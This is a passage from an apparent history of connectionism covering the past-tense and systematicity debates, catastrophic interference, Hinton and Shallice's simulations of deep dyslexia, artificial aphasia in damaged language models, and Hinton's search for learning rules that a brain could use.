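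It is less clear whether the network learned them as people do. Kirov and Cotterell compared its preferences on invented verbs with those of English speakers and found moderate correlations of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, higher than the rule-learning program's. But in a 2019 follow-up by Corkery and colleagues, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones, according to *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025).

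Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, tested transformers on a stranger pattern from Spanish. The verb *poner* ("to put") has the irregular stem *pong-* in *pongo* ("I put") and throughout the subjunctive (*ponga*, *pongas*), but not in *pones* or *pone*. Neither meaning nor sound explains this grouping. The best of five small transformers recovered it from real verbs, even when only a tenth of the training verbs had it. On invented verbs that 107 Spanish speakers had also completed, the networks extended the special stem across the subjunctive but not to the "I" form, whereas the speakers extended it most readily to the "I" form.

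Large language models learn from far more text and are not trained on verb tables. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented nouns such as "sottle" in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. The models were about as accurate as the people, but they did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek, which suggests that the amount of training text matters more than grammatical complexity.

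Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model uses rules, because a rule and a comparison with similar words predict the same answer for regular cases. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, therefore studied the choice between the endings "-ity" and "-ness", which varies. They fitted two programs to the public training text of the language model GPT-J, one that learns rules and one that compares words with stored examples. For invented adjectives ending in "-ous", the best example-based version matched GPT-J's choice 70% of the time and the best rule-based version 66%. For "-ive" the figures were 69% and 66%, too close to show which program matched GPT-J better.

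The individual cases are more informative than these small margins. GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", apparently because "manipulativeness" is common in its training text and "manipulativity" is rare, although most words ending in "-lative" take "-ity". This supports Rumelhart and McClelland's claim that a network can behave as if it followed a rule without containing one. GPT-J also differs from people, who are influenced by how many different words follow a pattern and much less by how often each word occurs.

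Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the debate. They thought the model's lasting effect was to make researchers pay attention to the statistics of the language people hear. Pinker and Prince were right about the 1986 network, but their wider conclusion that regular forms need a separate rule looks much weaker now that single networks inflect new words correctly.

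### John loves Mary

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made an objection that better results could not easily answer. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* starts from the observation that people's abilities to think come in related groups. Someone who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can memorise one page without the next.

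1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. To think a thought is to have a mental representation of it.
4. The best explanation is that both representations consist of the same parts (John, Mary and loving) in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
5. In a connectionist network, units only excite or inhibit one another. One unit can cause another to become active, but it cannot be a part of it as "John" is part of a sentence.
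6. So a network can have the first thought without being able to have the second, and connectionism does not explain why people never do.
7. Somebody could build a network that does combine symbols, but that network would only show how a brain might run a symbolic program. The psychology would still be symbolic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that patterns of activity can have parts. Hinton and colleagues had proposed units that each stand for an item in a particular role, such as John as the one who loves. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by turning on units for John and Bill as agents, for Mary and Sally as the ones acted on, and for loving and hating. The same units represent "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific units, such as one for "John as the lover of Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but the number needed would be comparable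 to the number of possible sentences.

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that connectionists, including Hinton and Smolensky, had already made many attempts to build structured representations. Smolensky developed the most general one, which gives each item and each role its own pattern of numbers and combines them by multiplication. To represent "John loves Mary", let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the lover's role (1, 1) and the loved one's role (1, −1). Multiplying each number in an item's pattern by each number in its role's pattern gives the values of four units, and adding the two sets of values gives the pattern for the whole thought.

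| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as loved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| John loves Mary | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary loves John | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

To find the lover in the third row, the network multiplies each pair of units by the lover's role, adds the products and divides by 2. Units 1 and 2 give (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and units 3 and 4 give (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together represent John. The other role gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which represent Mary. No single unit stands for either person, and any network that can represent the third row can also represent the fourth. Roles can be nested to represent more complicated thoughts, but each level multiplies the number of units.

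Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected this in 1990. The word "John" in a written sentence is physically there and can affect what happens next. They argued that a mathematician can extract John from the pattern 4, −2, 3, 1, but that John is not physically there and so cannot cause anything. They added that Smolensky could have chosen a network that represents one thought and not the other. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called the basic connectionist theory "absolutely indifferent" between the two designs.

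The complaint about causes is the weaker of the two. David Chalmers showed in 1990 that one network could compress sentences into patterns and another could take the pattern for an active sentence and, without unpacking it, produce the pattern for the passive version, so the hidden structure evidently affected the outcome. Even so, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists the models of Smolensky, Chalmers and others and finds it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

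Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that the complaint about indifference also applies to the symbolic approach. A programmer can write a symbolic program that uses the words "John", "Mary" and "loves" but accepts only some of their combinations. Symbols guarantee that the two names can be swapped only if the theory assumes that "John" and "Mary" belong to the same category and can fill either position. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation includes this assumption. If both sides may add assumptions, premise 6 no longer counts against connectionism alone.

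### Tests on new combinations

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran an experiment to test the disputed question. They trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice and turn left" into sequences of actions. When the training set was a random 80% of all the commands, the best networks got more than 99% of the rest right. In a harder test, the training set included "jump" only on its own, along with combinations of the other verbs such as "walk twice". The networks then got only about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right, though a person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" has no trouble with them.

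Five years later Lake and Baroni got a very different result from a small transformer. They trained it on a long series of miniature languages in which the same invented words kept changing meaning, so memorising was useless and the network had to work out each new language from a few examples. On a test of this kind, people gave the expected answer 81% of the time and the network 82%. It also solved nearly all the "jump" commands. But it failed completely when the correct sequence of actions was longer than any it had practised.

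The titles of *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) suggest that defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn are unmoved. The 2026 paper says, however, that there are excellent reasons to doubt Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion that a network can at best implement a symbolic system.

Today's language models can easily swap John and Mary, so the argument no longer identifies something that networks cannot do. The remaining question is how to explain the ability. Lake and Baroni's transformer acquired it through practice in recombining words, not from the design of the network. If people also acquire it through practice, premise 2 does not require the mind's basic design to guarantee it.

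### New learning that wipes out old

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found a problem that worried connectionists more, because they could reproduce it on their own computers. McCloskey and Cohen used backpropagation to train a network on the 17 facts that add 1 to a number from 1 to 9, in either order. Once it had learned these, they trained it on the 17 corresponding facts for 2, as a school might. The network learned the new facts quickly but lost the old ones. At first it even lost 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

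McCloskey and Cohen also simulated a 1959 experiment in which people learned a list of word pairs, then a second list that paired the same first words with new partners. After many trials on the second list, people could still recall about half of the original partners. The network's recall of them fell almost to zero long before it had learned the second list as well as people do. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference.

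Its cause is the overlap between patterns that makes distributed representations useful. For a simple output unit that learns by the delta rule, training on item B changes the output for item A by

η × error on B × overlap,

where the overlap is the sum, over all the input units, of the activity in A times the activity in B. This is why, in the earlier example of four animals, learning about gibbons also lowered the value for chimpanzees. With no overlap the old knowledge would have been safe, but the network could not have generalised from one animal to another.

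Earlier demonstrations had avoided the problem by mixing old and new examples. Hinton's family-tree network trained on all its facts in every sweep. Even in the past-tense network, the ten early verbs stayed in the training set when the others were added, which is why their irregular forms recovered.

### Two learning speeds

McClelland treated the failure as a clue to how the brain is organised. He worked with Bruce McNaughton, a neuroscientist who recorded from cells in the rat hippocampus, and Randall O'Reilly, then a student at Carnegie Mellon. In 1995 they proposed that the brain needs two learning systems because no single one can both learn quickly and generalise well. In their theory, the hippocampus stores individual experiences immediately, using patterns with few active cells and little overlap. The cortex learns slowly, using overlapping patterns that capture what many experiences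 have in common.

They illustrated this with a network that had learned facts about birds and fish. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. Training on the penguin alone was fast but damaged what the network had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the old examples, the network learned it slowly and the damage was slight. In their theory, the hippocampus makes such mixing possible by storing the new facts and replaying them to the cortex repeatedly, among other experiences.

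Evidence from neuroscience fitted the theory. People with damage to the hippocampus often lose memories of the months or years before the injury but keep older ones, as one would expect if the cortex gradually takes over the memories. McNaughton and Matthew Wilson had also reported in 1994 that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. This shows replay in the hippocampus, but not that the replay teaches the cortex or serves to avoid interference.

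Some researchers doubt that the brain needs such protection. In *Model of human cognition* (2025), a neuron fires only if most of its inputs are active together. A new pattern that shares eight of an old pattern's sixteen inputs supplies only half the excitation required, so it need not disturb the old memory.

Engineers have borrowed from the theory. DeepMind's game-playing network of 2015 stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples from them. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, also at DeepMind, instead protected old skills by slowing changes to the weights that mattered most for them. Interference is still an open problem. *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (2025) applies the two-system idea to networks that must keep learning, and *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) cites both McCloskey and Cohen's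 paper and the 1995 reply. Developers of most language models avoid interference by training them on an enormous mixture of text and then freezing the weights, so conversations don't change what the model has stored.

### Minsky and Papert return

In 1988 Minsky and Papert published an expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, with a new prologue and epilogue answering Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who had called their pessimism misplaced. They wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969. They saw backpropagation as just a way of computing a slope, and following slopes downhill as an old method with well-known limits. They also argued that success on problems with a handful of inputs was little evidence of success on large ones, because the number of examples needed, or the size of the weights, might become unmanageably large.

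The symmetry network that had pleased Rumelhart and colleagues shows why this worry was reasonable. Each extra pair of inputs needs a weight twice as large as the last, so in a row of 40 inputs the largest weight must be 524,288 times the smallest. Nobody in 1988 had a theorem or a large experiment showing that useful problems would scale any better.

Networks with millions and later billions of weights, running on far faster hardware, learned to recognise images and produce language, and they generally improved as they grew. Minsky and Papert had expected gradient descent to get large networks stuck in poor solutions, but extra weights usually provided ways round them, as Rumelhart and colleagues had suggested after their small experiments.

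Their caution still holds for some of the problems they chose. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah examined a version of parity in which the network must discover which inputs matter. As the number of inputs grows, the slope carries almost no information about the answer, and in their experiments training failed once there were about 30 inputs.

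## Simulating damaged reading, from 1987

Hinton and the British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice asked whether a damaged network would make the same mistakes as a person with brain damage. Shallice was at the Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, where Hinton had once worked. They described their model in a technical report in 1989 and a journal article in 1991. Guest and colleagues (2020) count this work among the earliest uses of simulated damage to explain the effects of real damage.

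### Deep dyslexia

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, may read RIVER aloud as "ocean" or NIGHT as "sleep". They also confuse words that look alike, reading SCANDAL as "sandals", and some errors, such as "skirt" for SHIRT, are of both kinds. They cannot pronounce invented words, and they read concrete words such as TABLE better than abstract ones such as JUSTICE. John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described two such patients in 1973, and by 1980 the psychologist Max Coltheart had added 15 more.

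Psychologists usually drew reading as boxes joined by arrows, with one box each for letters, meanings and sounds. In this scheme, errors of meaning suggest damage at or after the meaning box, and errors of shape suggest damage before it, so a patient who makes both kinds seems to have two injuries. But nearly every patient who made errors of meaning also made errors of shape, and if the injuries were separate, many people should have had only one. Perhaps the two brain regions lie close together, so one stroke usually damages both, but this explains little else about the disorder.

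Hinton already had a clue from the small Boltzmann machine that he and Sejnowski had trained on three-letter words. When it lost one unit, it made few errors, but in more than half of them it produced the exact meaning of a different word. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, note that these wrong words resembled the right ones in spelling or meaning more often than expected by chance.

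### A network that reads 40 words

Hinton and Shallice's network takes in the spelling of a word and produces its meaning. They used 40 words of three or four letters, eight from each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. The network has four groups of units.

- 28 letter units, each for one letter in one position, as in the letter model of 1981
- 40 intermediate units
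- 68 meaning units, for features such as "has legs" or "found on farms"
- 60 clean-up units, which receive activity from the meaning units and send activity back to them.

Hinton and Shallice represented each word's meaning as a pattern of about 15 active meaning units, which they chose by hand. The clean-up units let combinations of features affect other features. For example, something that is green and found in woods is probably alive, though neither fact alone implies it. This feedback lets the network develop an attractor for each word's meaning. To keep the network small, they included only a random quarter of the possible connections between groups.

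They trained it with a version of backpropagation for recurrent networks. For each word, the units updated their activity seven times, and the procedure corrected any error in the meaning during the last three updates. After about 1,000 sweeps through the words, every meaning unit was within 0.1 of its correct value.

Then they removed some of the units or connections at random, or added noise to the weights. A damaged network rarely produces any word's meaning exactly, so they needed a rule for what counted as an answer. They compared the pattern with each word's meaning:

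match = (sum over units of activity in one pattern × activity in the other) / (length of one pattern × length of the other),

where a pattern's length is the square root of the sum of its squared activities. Identical patterns score 1. The best-matching word counted as the answer if it scored above 0.8 and beat the next best by at least 0.05. If the damaged network turned on exactly 15 units, for instance, 13 of them would have to belong to a word with 15 features. Otherwise, Hinton and Shallice recorded no answer.

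They counted an error as one of shape if the two words shared a letter and as one of meaning if they shared a category. For CAT, "cot" is an error of shape, "dog" is an error of meaning, "rat" is both and "mug" is neither. Plaut and Shallice later rebuilt the network and found these percentages of each type among its wrong answers.

| Damaged connections | Shape only | Meaning only | Both | Neither |
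|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to intermediate units | 30.3 | 24.6 | 36.5 | 8.5 |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 8.1 | 41.9 | 46.5 | 3.5 |
| Clean-up to meaning units | 6.1 | 32.7 | 61.2 | 0 |
| Words picked at random | 29.9 | 11.8 | 6.2 | 52.2 |

The percentages in each row add up to 100, so a rise in one type of error lowers the others. This makes errors of shape alone look no more common than chance. Hinton and Shallice therefore compared each type with the unrelated errors. In the second row there are 2.3 errors of shape for every unrelated one, compared with 0.6 for words picked at random. By this measure, errors of shape, of meaning and of both were all more common than chance after damage almost anywhere in the original network.

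Errors that both looked like the right word and shared its category were also more common than coincidence could explain. Some words that look like the right one happen to share its category, and some words from its category happen to share a letter with it. In the first row, such coincidences would account for at most about 20 of the 36.5 percentage points.

The network matched the patients least closely in its number of errors. The rebuilt network gave a wrong word on only 1% to 4% of trials, and when it failed, it usually gave no answer. In seven patients, wrong words made up 25% to 95% of failures. But the network often retained some information about the words it could not name. When Hinton and Shallice cut all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it named 40% of the words correctly. For 92% of the rest, the pattern was still closer to the correct category than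 to any other.

### Why damage anywhere gives the same mixture

CAT and COT have almost the same spelling but unrelated meanings, which is difficult for networks because they tend to give similar outputs to similar inputs. Attractors get round this difficulty because the spelling only has to produce a rough first pattern within the region from which the network settles into the right meaning. The first patterns for CAT and COT can therefore be close together, provided they are on opposite sides of the border between their regions.

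If damage to the clean-up units shifts the border, the first pattern for CAT may end up on the wrong side, and the network settles into the meaning of "cot". Damage to only the part of the network that deals with meaning can therefore make it confuse words that look alike. Damage near the letters leaves the border in place but shifts the first pattern, which may then fall in the region of a word with a similar meaning, such as "dog". Spelling and meaning both affect the errors wherever the damage is, because spelling affects where the network starts and meaning affects where it can end up.

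Damage near the network's letter input gave relatively more errors of shape, and damage further on gave relatively more errors of meaning. The proportions also vary among patients, and more widely. One patient made four times as many errors of meaning as of shape, and another made 15 times as many errors of shape as of meaning.

### Which design choices mattered

One network with one set of words might have produced the mixture of errors by accident, so David Plaut, of Carnegie Mellon, and Shallice built five alternatives. These included one with no direct connections between meaning units, one with fewer units but every possible connection between groups, and one with the clean-up units placed before the meaning units. They also tried a different code for letters, a learning procedure related to the Boltzmann machine, a new set of words, and an added network that turned meanings into sounds.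 The mixture appeared in all these versions.

The pattern of errors disappeared only when the damage was to the last attractors in the network or came after them. In the version with early clean-up, removing 30% of the connections into the meaning units left 14% of the words correct and produced no wrong words, because there were no attractors beyond the damage to turn a garbled pattern into a definite word. Attractors both protect a network from damage and cause its errors. After equal damage near the letters, the fully connected network, which had stronger attractors, gave 38% right and 32% wrong answers, while a sparser network gave 22% right and 12% wrong.

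The original finding of a surplus of errors of both kinds held up in only some designs. The tests also gave an unexpected explanation for errors such as reading SYMPATHY as "orchestra", which seem to need a mistake of shape (symphony) followed by one of meaning. One network read PLAN as "tart". Its damaged part produced roughly the meaning of "flan", and the intact part that followed turned this into the sound of a related word.

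Plaut and Shallice worked on this at Toronto with Hinton's guidance. They wrote that he deserved to be a co-author but "would not be persuaded to be included". The three wrote a popular account together, *Simulating Brain Damage* (1993), for Scientific American.

### Abstract and concrete words

To explain why patients read concrete words better than abstract ones, Plaut and Shallice trained a network on 20 pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as TART and TACT. They gave the concrete words 18.2 meaning features on average and the abstract words 4.7. This assumption had some independent support, since Gregory Jones had found that people can more easily make statements about words that are easy to picture.

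| Connections removed | Concrete words correct (%) | Abstract words correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of letter to intermediate | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| 20% of intermediate to meaning | 28.2 | 10.0 |
| 20% of meaning to clean-up | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| 70% of meaning to clean-up | 28.4 | 42.7 |
| 70% of clean-up to meaning | 12.2 | 21.6 |

An abstract word activates few meaning units, so the clean-up units can give it little support and reading it depends mostly on the direct path from the letters. Damage to the direct path affects abstract words most, because the clean-up units can restore missing features of concrete words. Severe damage to the clean-up connections removes this support, and the network then reads abstract words better than concrete ones.

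The reversal matters because it resembles the reading of a patient known as CAV, who read 55% of abstract words correctly but only 36% of concrete ones. Elizabeth Warrington described CAV, and she and Shallice had earlier taken such cases as a sign that the brain stores abstract and concrete meanings in different places. The network produced both patterns without separate stores.

Three patients fit the theory badly because they made errors of meaning in reading but none purely of shape. Plaut and Shallice suggested that these patients noticed errors of shape and suppressed them, or that they had the usual kind of injury in an unusual form. They admitted neither explanation was completely satisfactory. Coltheart preferred a different theory, in which people with deep dyslexia read with the right half of the brain, as some patients who have lost the use of the left half do. But one patient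 with many of the symptoms lost the ability to read after a second stroke on the left side.

Evidence from healthy readers supports the attractor account of reading. In *Attractor dynamics in word recognition*, McLeod, Shallice and Plaut (2000) showed people degraded words and found errors of both shape and meaning. An undamaged attractor network made the same combination of errors when its input was degraded.

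### Reading aloud with and without rules

Hinton and Shallice's network reads only through meaning. Healthy readers can also go straight from letters to sounds, since they can pronounce an invented word such as MAVE. Converting letters to sounds is difficult in English because HAVE breaks the pattern that GAVE and SAVE follow. Coltheart proposed two routes, one that looks up whole words in a mental dictionary, which is necessary for exceptions such as HAVE, and one that applies rules for turning letters into sounds, which is necessary for invented words such as MAVE. Coltheart and colleagues based the dictionary route of their 2001 program on McClelland and Rumelhart's letter model.

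Mark Seidenberg and McClelland had proposed an alternative in 1989. They trained a network with one layer of hidden units on about 2,900 words, with no dictionary and no rules, and it learned to pronounce both regular and irregular words. But critics found that it acceptably pronounced only about 60% of a set of invented words, compared with more than 90% for people. The network coded words as overlapping triples, as the past-tense network had, so what it learned about a letter in one setting did not carry over to others. In 1996, Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Karalyn Patterson replaced the triples with units for letters and letter groups in each part of the syllable. The new network read invented words about as well as people did.

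It also explained why irregular spelling slows people down mainly on rare words. Suppose the unit for the correct sound has a total input of 0 for a rare irregular word and 2 for a common one, and that a regular spelling adds 2 to either. The unit's output follows an S-shaped curve, so a regular spelling raises it from 0.50 to 0.88 for the rare word, but only from 0.88 to 0.98 for the common one.

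Coltheart's best evidence came from two opposite disorders. People with surface dyslexia can read invented words but pronounce PINT to rhyme with "mint". People with phonological dyslexia read familiar words well but not invented ones. Damage to the dictionary route explains the first disorder, and damage to the rules explains the second.

Damage to the 1996 network could not reproduce the most severe surface dyslexia. Plaut and his co-authors therefore proposed that meaning also helps people to pronounce words, especially rare irregular ones, so the direct path from letters to sounds never fully learns them. When damage disrupts this help, readers mispronounce those words. Coltheart's theory also has two routes, but one contains rules and the other a list of words, whereas in the connectionist theory both routes learn gradually from examples and contribute to every word.

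Plaut (1998), in *A Connectionist Approach to Word Reading and Acquired Dyslexia*, acknowledged new empirical challenges to the networks. Because they produced a whole word at once, they did not explain why people take longer to read longer words. Plaut's next network pronounced one sound at a time and could look again at letters that caused difficulty.

Semantic dementia is a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings. As the connectionist theory predicts, most people who have it also begin to misread irregular words, but a few read well despite severe loss of meaning. Dilkina, McClelland and Plaut (2008), in *A single-system account of semantic and lexical deficits*, simulated five patients, including some of these exceptions, with a network in which one central layer handled both meanings and words. Differences between individuals, such as how much they had read before the illness,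 were enough to produce both patterns. The network could fit the same patient in several ways, though, so the simulations show that one system can produce both patterns but don't establish that people have only one.

### Can opposite losses reveal separate modules?

Neuropsychologists use the term double dissociation for cases where one patient has lost ability A but not B, and another has lost B but not A. The first patient alone might only show that B is easier, but a difference in difficulty cannot explain both. Many neuropsychologists took double dissociations as strong evidence that A and B depend on separate modules, or specialised parts, of the mind.

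The networks weakened the case for inferring separate modules from double dissociations. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, note that standard reasoning would lead researchers to infer separate modules for abstract and concrete words in a network that has none. Misleading patterns can also arise by chance. After one kind of damage, Hinton and Shallice's network named 75% of the foods correctly but at most 34% of any other category. A second copy, trained from different random weights, showed no such effect. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and argued that they were just the two ends of a bell curve of results.

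Plaut and Shallice's network has two parts with different functions, the direct path and the clean-up path. The opposite losses, known as a double dissociation, correctly indicate that such parts exist, but it would be wrong to conclude that one handles abstract words and the other concrete ones. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater found in 1995 that small networks in which every unit serves every item can show opposite losses, but that these largely vanish in bigger networks. Chater still concluded that double dissociation does not reliably reveal the mind's structure as a general principle, so each case must be judged on its merits. In practice, defenders of the method hold a similar position. They reply that they never needed such a principle, and treat a double dissociation as ordinary evidence that one explanation may fit better than another.

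Simulated damage has its own weakness, because researchers must choose how to inflict it. Guest and colleagues found that removing units, removing connections and adding noise can have different effects, which also depend on details of the training. A prediction made in advance is therefore better evidence than a match to known symptoms. Plaut made one in the 1990s, when he found that damaged networks recovered more broadly if he retrained them on untypical members of a category than on typical ones, the reverse of what most therapists would have expected. Swathi Kiran and Cynthia Thompson later tested this on a few people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Practising the names of untypical birds or vegetables also helped with typical ones, but not the other way round.

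### Damaging language models

Since 2025 several groups have tried to produce aphasia in large language models, often Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and has reduced grammar, or Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reports both after damage to selected parts of a model made of many specialised sub-networks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, added random damage as a control. They found that damage aimed at one type of aphasia produced more aphasia-like language than random damage of the same size.

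The closest successor to Hinton and Shallice's experiment uses picture naming. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang and colleagues (2026) damaged a model that handles both images and text. It matched the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors, except that it substituted similar-sounding words much less often than the patients who mainly make that error.

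Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, are more sceptical. They set between a quarter and all of the weights in one component to zero in five small models, then used another AI model to check 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared, but in different proportions from people's. The damaged models got stuck repeating themselves in 43% of outputs, compared with 11% of human responses. They almost never had trouble finding a word, which people did in 22% of responses. Of 306 human samples that experts had scored, 50 fitted a classic type of aphasia, but none of 255 samples from models did. Roll and colleagues conclude that the types of aphasia reflect how the human brain is organised and do not follow from the structure of language itself.

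In October, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reported much closer matches. It used a search that removes attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between words, until a classifier trained on patients' transcripts rates the output as the intended type of aphasia. This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, and experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the outputs. But the search shows only that some set of removals can produce such output, and the damage from a stroke is not chosen to produce particular symptoms. Hinton and Shallice had removed connections at random and found the same mixture of errors almost everywhere in the network, which is better evidence that the errors come from how the network is organised. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably, so the matches do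 not show that these models have separate parts for grammar and meaning.

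## Looking for a learning rule the brain could use, from 1987

Hinton and Shallice's reading network learned by backpropagation, which Hinton and his co-authors had conceded in 1986 was not a plausible account of how the brain learns. This was awkward for researchers who hoped to explain the mind with brain-like models, and Hinton has spent much of his career since looking for a more plausible rule.

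### Why backpropagation looks wrong for a brain

Crick (1989) raised the complaint in *Nature*, in *The recent excitement about neural networks*. He had contributed to the San Diego group's book, but he now judged most neural networks "unrealistic in important respects". He objected in part to the backward pass. A neuron's signals travel one way along its axon, the long fibre that carries its output, but backpropagation seems to need error signals that travel rapidly back along the same fibre.

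The brain could use separate return fibres, which are plentiful in the cortex, to carry error signals back. But a hidden unit's error signal is a sum of the output units' errors, each weighted by the strength of the forward connection to that output unit. The return fibres would therefore need the same strengths as the forward ones, and the brain has no obvious way to copy the strength of one connection to another elsewhere. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987.

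Even with matching weights, backpropagation would require a neuron to send two kinds of signal. In the forward pass it would send its activity, and in the backward pass the rate at which the error changes with its input, a rate that may be negative. In his 2014 slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton lists this among three "obvious" reasons why the brain cannot be using the method. The other two are that neurons lack matching return connections and that they send brief spikes instead of graded numbers.

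Timing is another difficulty. A network has to finish its forward pass and keep the results until the errors come back, but the eyes keep sending the brain new images. The problem is worse in recurrent networks, where the errors have to travel back through every earlier time step. Hinton told AIhub that a system processing video in real time cannot do this, and that there is "no way in hell" the brain does.

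Backpropagation also needs someone to supply the correct outputs. In *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, Hinton (1992) was most impressed that the brain learns to create its internal representations without explicit instructions.

Hinton takes the objection about spikes least seriously. He points out that a person has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain has about 100,000 adjustable connections for every second of experience. A network with so many connections and so little data can easily fit chance patterns in the data. Random noise in the units' activity discourages this, and neurons provide such noise by firing at random moments.

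### Recirculation

In *Learning Representations by Recirculation*, Hinton and McClelland tried to train a network without the backward pass. They presented the method at the first NIPS conference in 1987, and the proceedings came out in 1988. Their network has a group each of visible and hidden units, connected in a loop. It has to find a code in the hidden units from which it can reconstruct the visible pattern, so the correct output is the pattern itself.

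Activity goes round the loop twice.

1. The visible units take on the pattern v₀, and the hidden units respond with h₁.
2. The hidden units send their activity back, which produces a reconstruction. The visible units move part of the way from the original towards it, to v₂.
3. The visible units send v₂ round the loop, and the hidden units respond with h₃.

The weights then change by

hidden-to-visible weight: ε × h₁ × (v₀ − v₂)
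visible-to-hidden weight: ε × v₂ × (h₁ − h₃).

Each connection needs only the activity of the sending unit and the change in the receiving unit's activity. The units send only ordinary activity.

To see why this works, suppose the weights are the same in both directions and each visible unit's output equals its total input. A hidden unit has weights of 1 and −1 to two visible units, whose values are 1 and 0. Its total input is 1, so its output is 0.731. The reconstruction is 0.731 and −0.731, which leaves errors of 0.269 and 0.731. Backpropagation would multiply these errors by the weights and add the results, giving −0.462. It would then multiply that sum by the slope of the hidden unit's curve, giving −0.091.

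In recirculation, if the visible units move a quarter of the way towards the reconstruction, they reach 0.933 and −0.183. The hidden unit's total input rises to 1.116 and its output to 0.753, so h₁ − h₃ is −0.022, very nearly a quarter of −0.091. The change in the hidden unit's activity gives the error with the slope already included, so the rule works even if the shape of the curve is unknown.

Hinton and McClelland tested the rule on a network with four visible and two hidden units, which had to find a different code for each of four patterns. They started the weights at small random values and did not make them symmetric. The network succeeded after 48 weight updates on average, and after 202 in the slowest of 100 runs. This was roughly as fast as backpropagation.

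The weights became symmetric, up to a constant factor, by themselves. If a visible unit excites a hidden unit, the two tend to be active together. The hidden unit is then active just when the visible unit should be more active in the reconstruction, so the rule strengthens the return connection. Early in training, the changes to the visible-to-hidden weights were only randomly related to the changes that would reduce the error. They became useful once the return weights had aligned with the visible-to-hidden weights.

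Hinton and McClelland had no proof for longer loops with several hidden layers, only an informal argument. The method could also only reconstruct inputs, whereas a brain has to learn that one thing leads to another. Randall O'Reilly, McClelland's student, removed this limit in 1996. In his version, the network first settles into its own guess, then settles again with the actual outcome imposed on its output units, and each weight changes according to the difference. The brain would still need some way to tell a guess from an outcome.

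### Finding depth by agreement

Suzanna Becker, a doctoral student at Toronto, and Hinton worked instead on removing the need for a teacher. They used random-dot stereograms, pairs of images that look like meaningless specks to either eye alone. Patches of dots in one image are shifted sideways relative to the other, and the size of the shift corresponds to depth. People who view one image with each eye see a surface standing out.

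In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton gave neighbouring patches of a stereogram to separate small networks, or modules, and trained the modules to produce outputs that agreed. Neighbouring patches contain different dots but usually lie on the same surface, so the modules could agree by representing depth. They learned to do this without any prior knowledge of a third dimension. Becker and Hinton suggested that modules could be trained in the same way on vision and touch, or on successive views of a turning object.

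Two modules that always put out the same constant would agree perfectly and be useless. The training therefore rewards outputs that vary from one example to the next but differ little from each other. cybertronai's *Random-dot stereograms (Imax)*, a rerun by the group that repeated the family-trees experiment, scores this as

score = ½ × ln[(variance of a + variance of b) / variance of (a − b)],

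where a and b are the outputs of the two modules. If both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the difference has a variance of 2 and the score is 0. If their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a variance of 0.2 and the score is 1.15.

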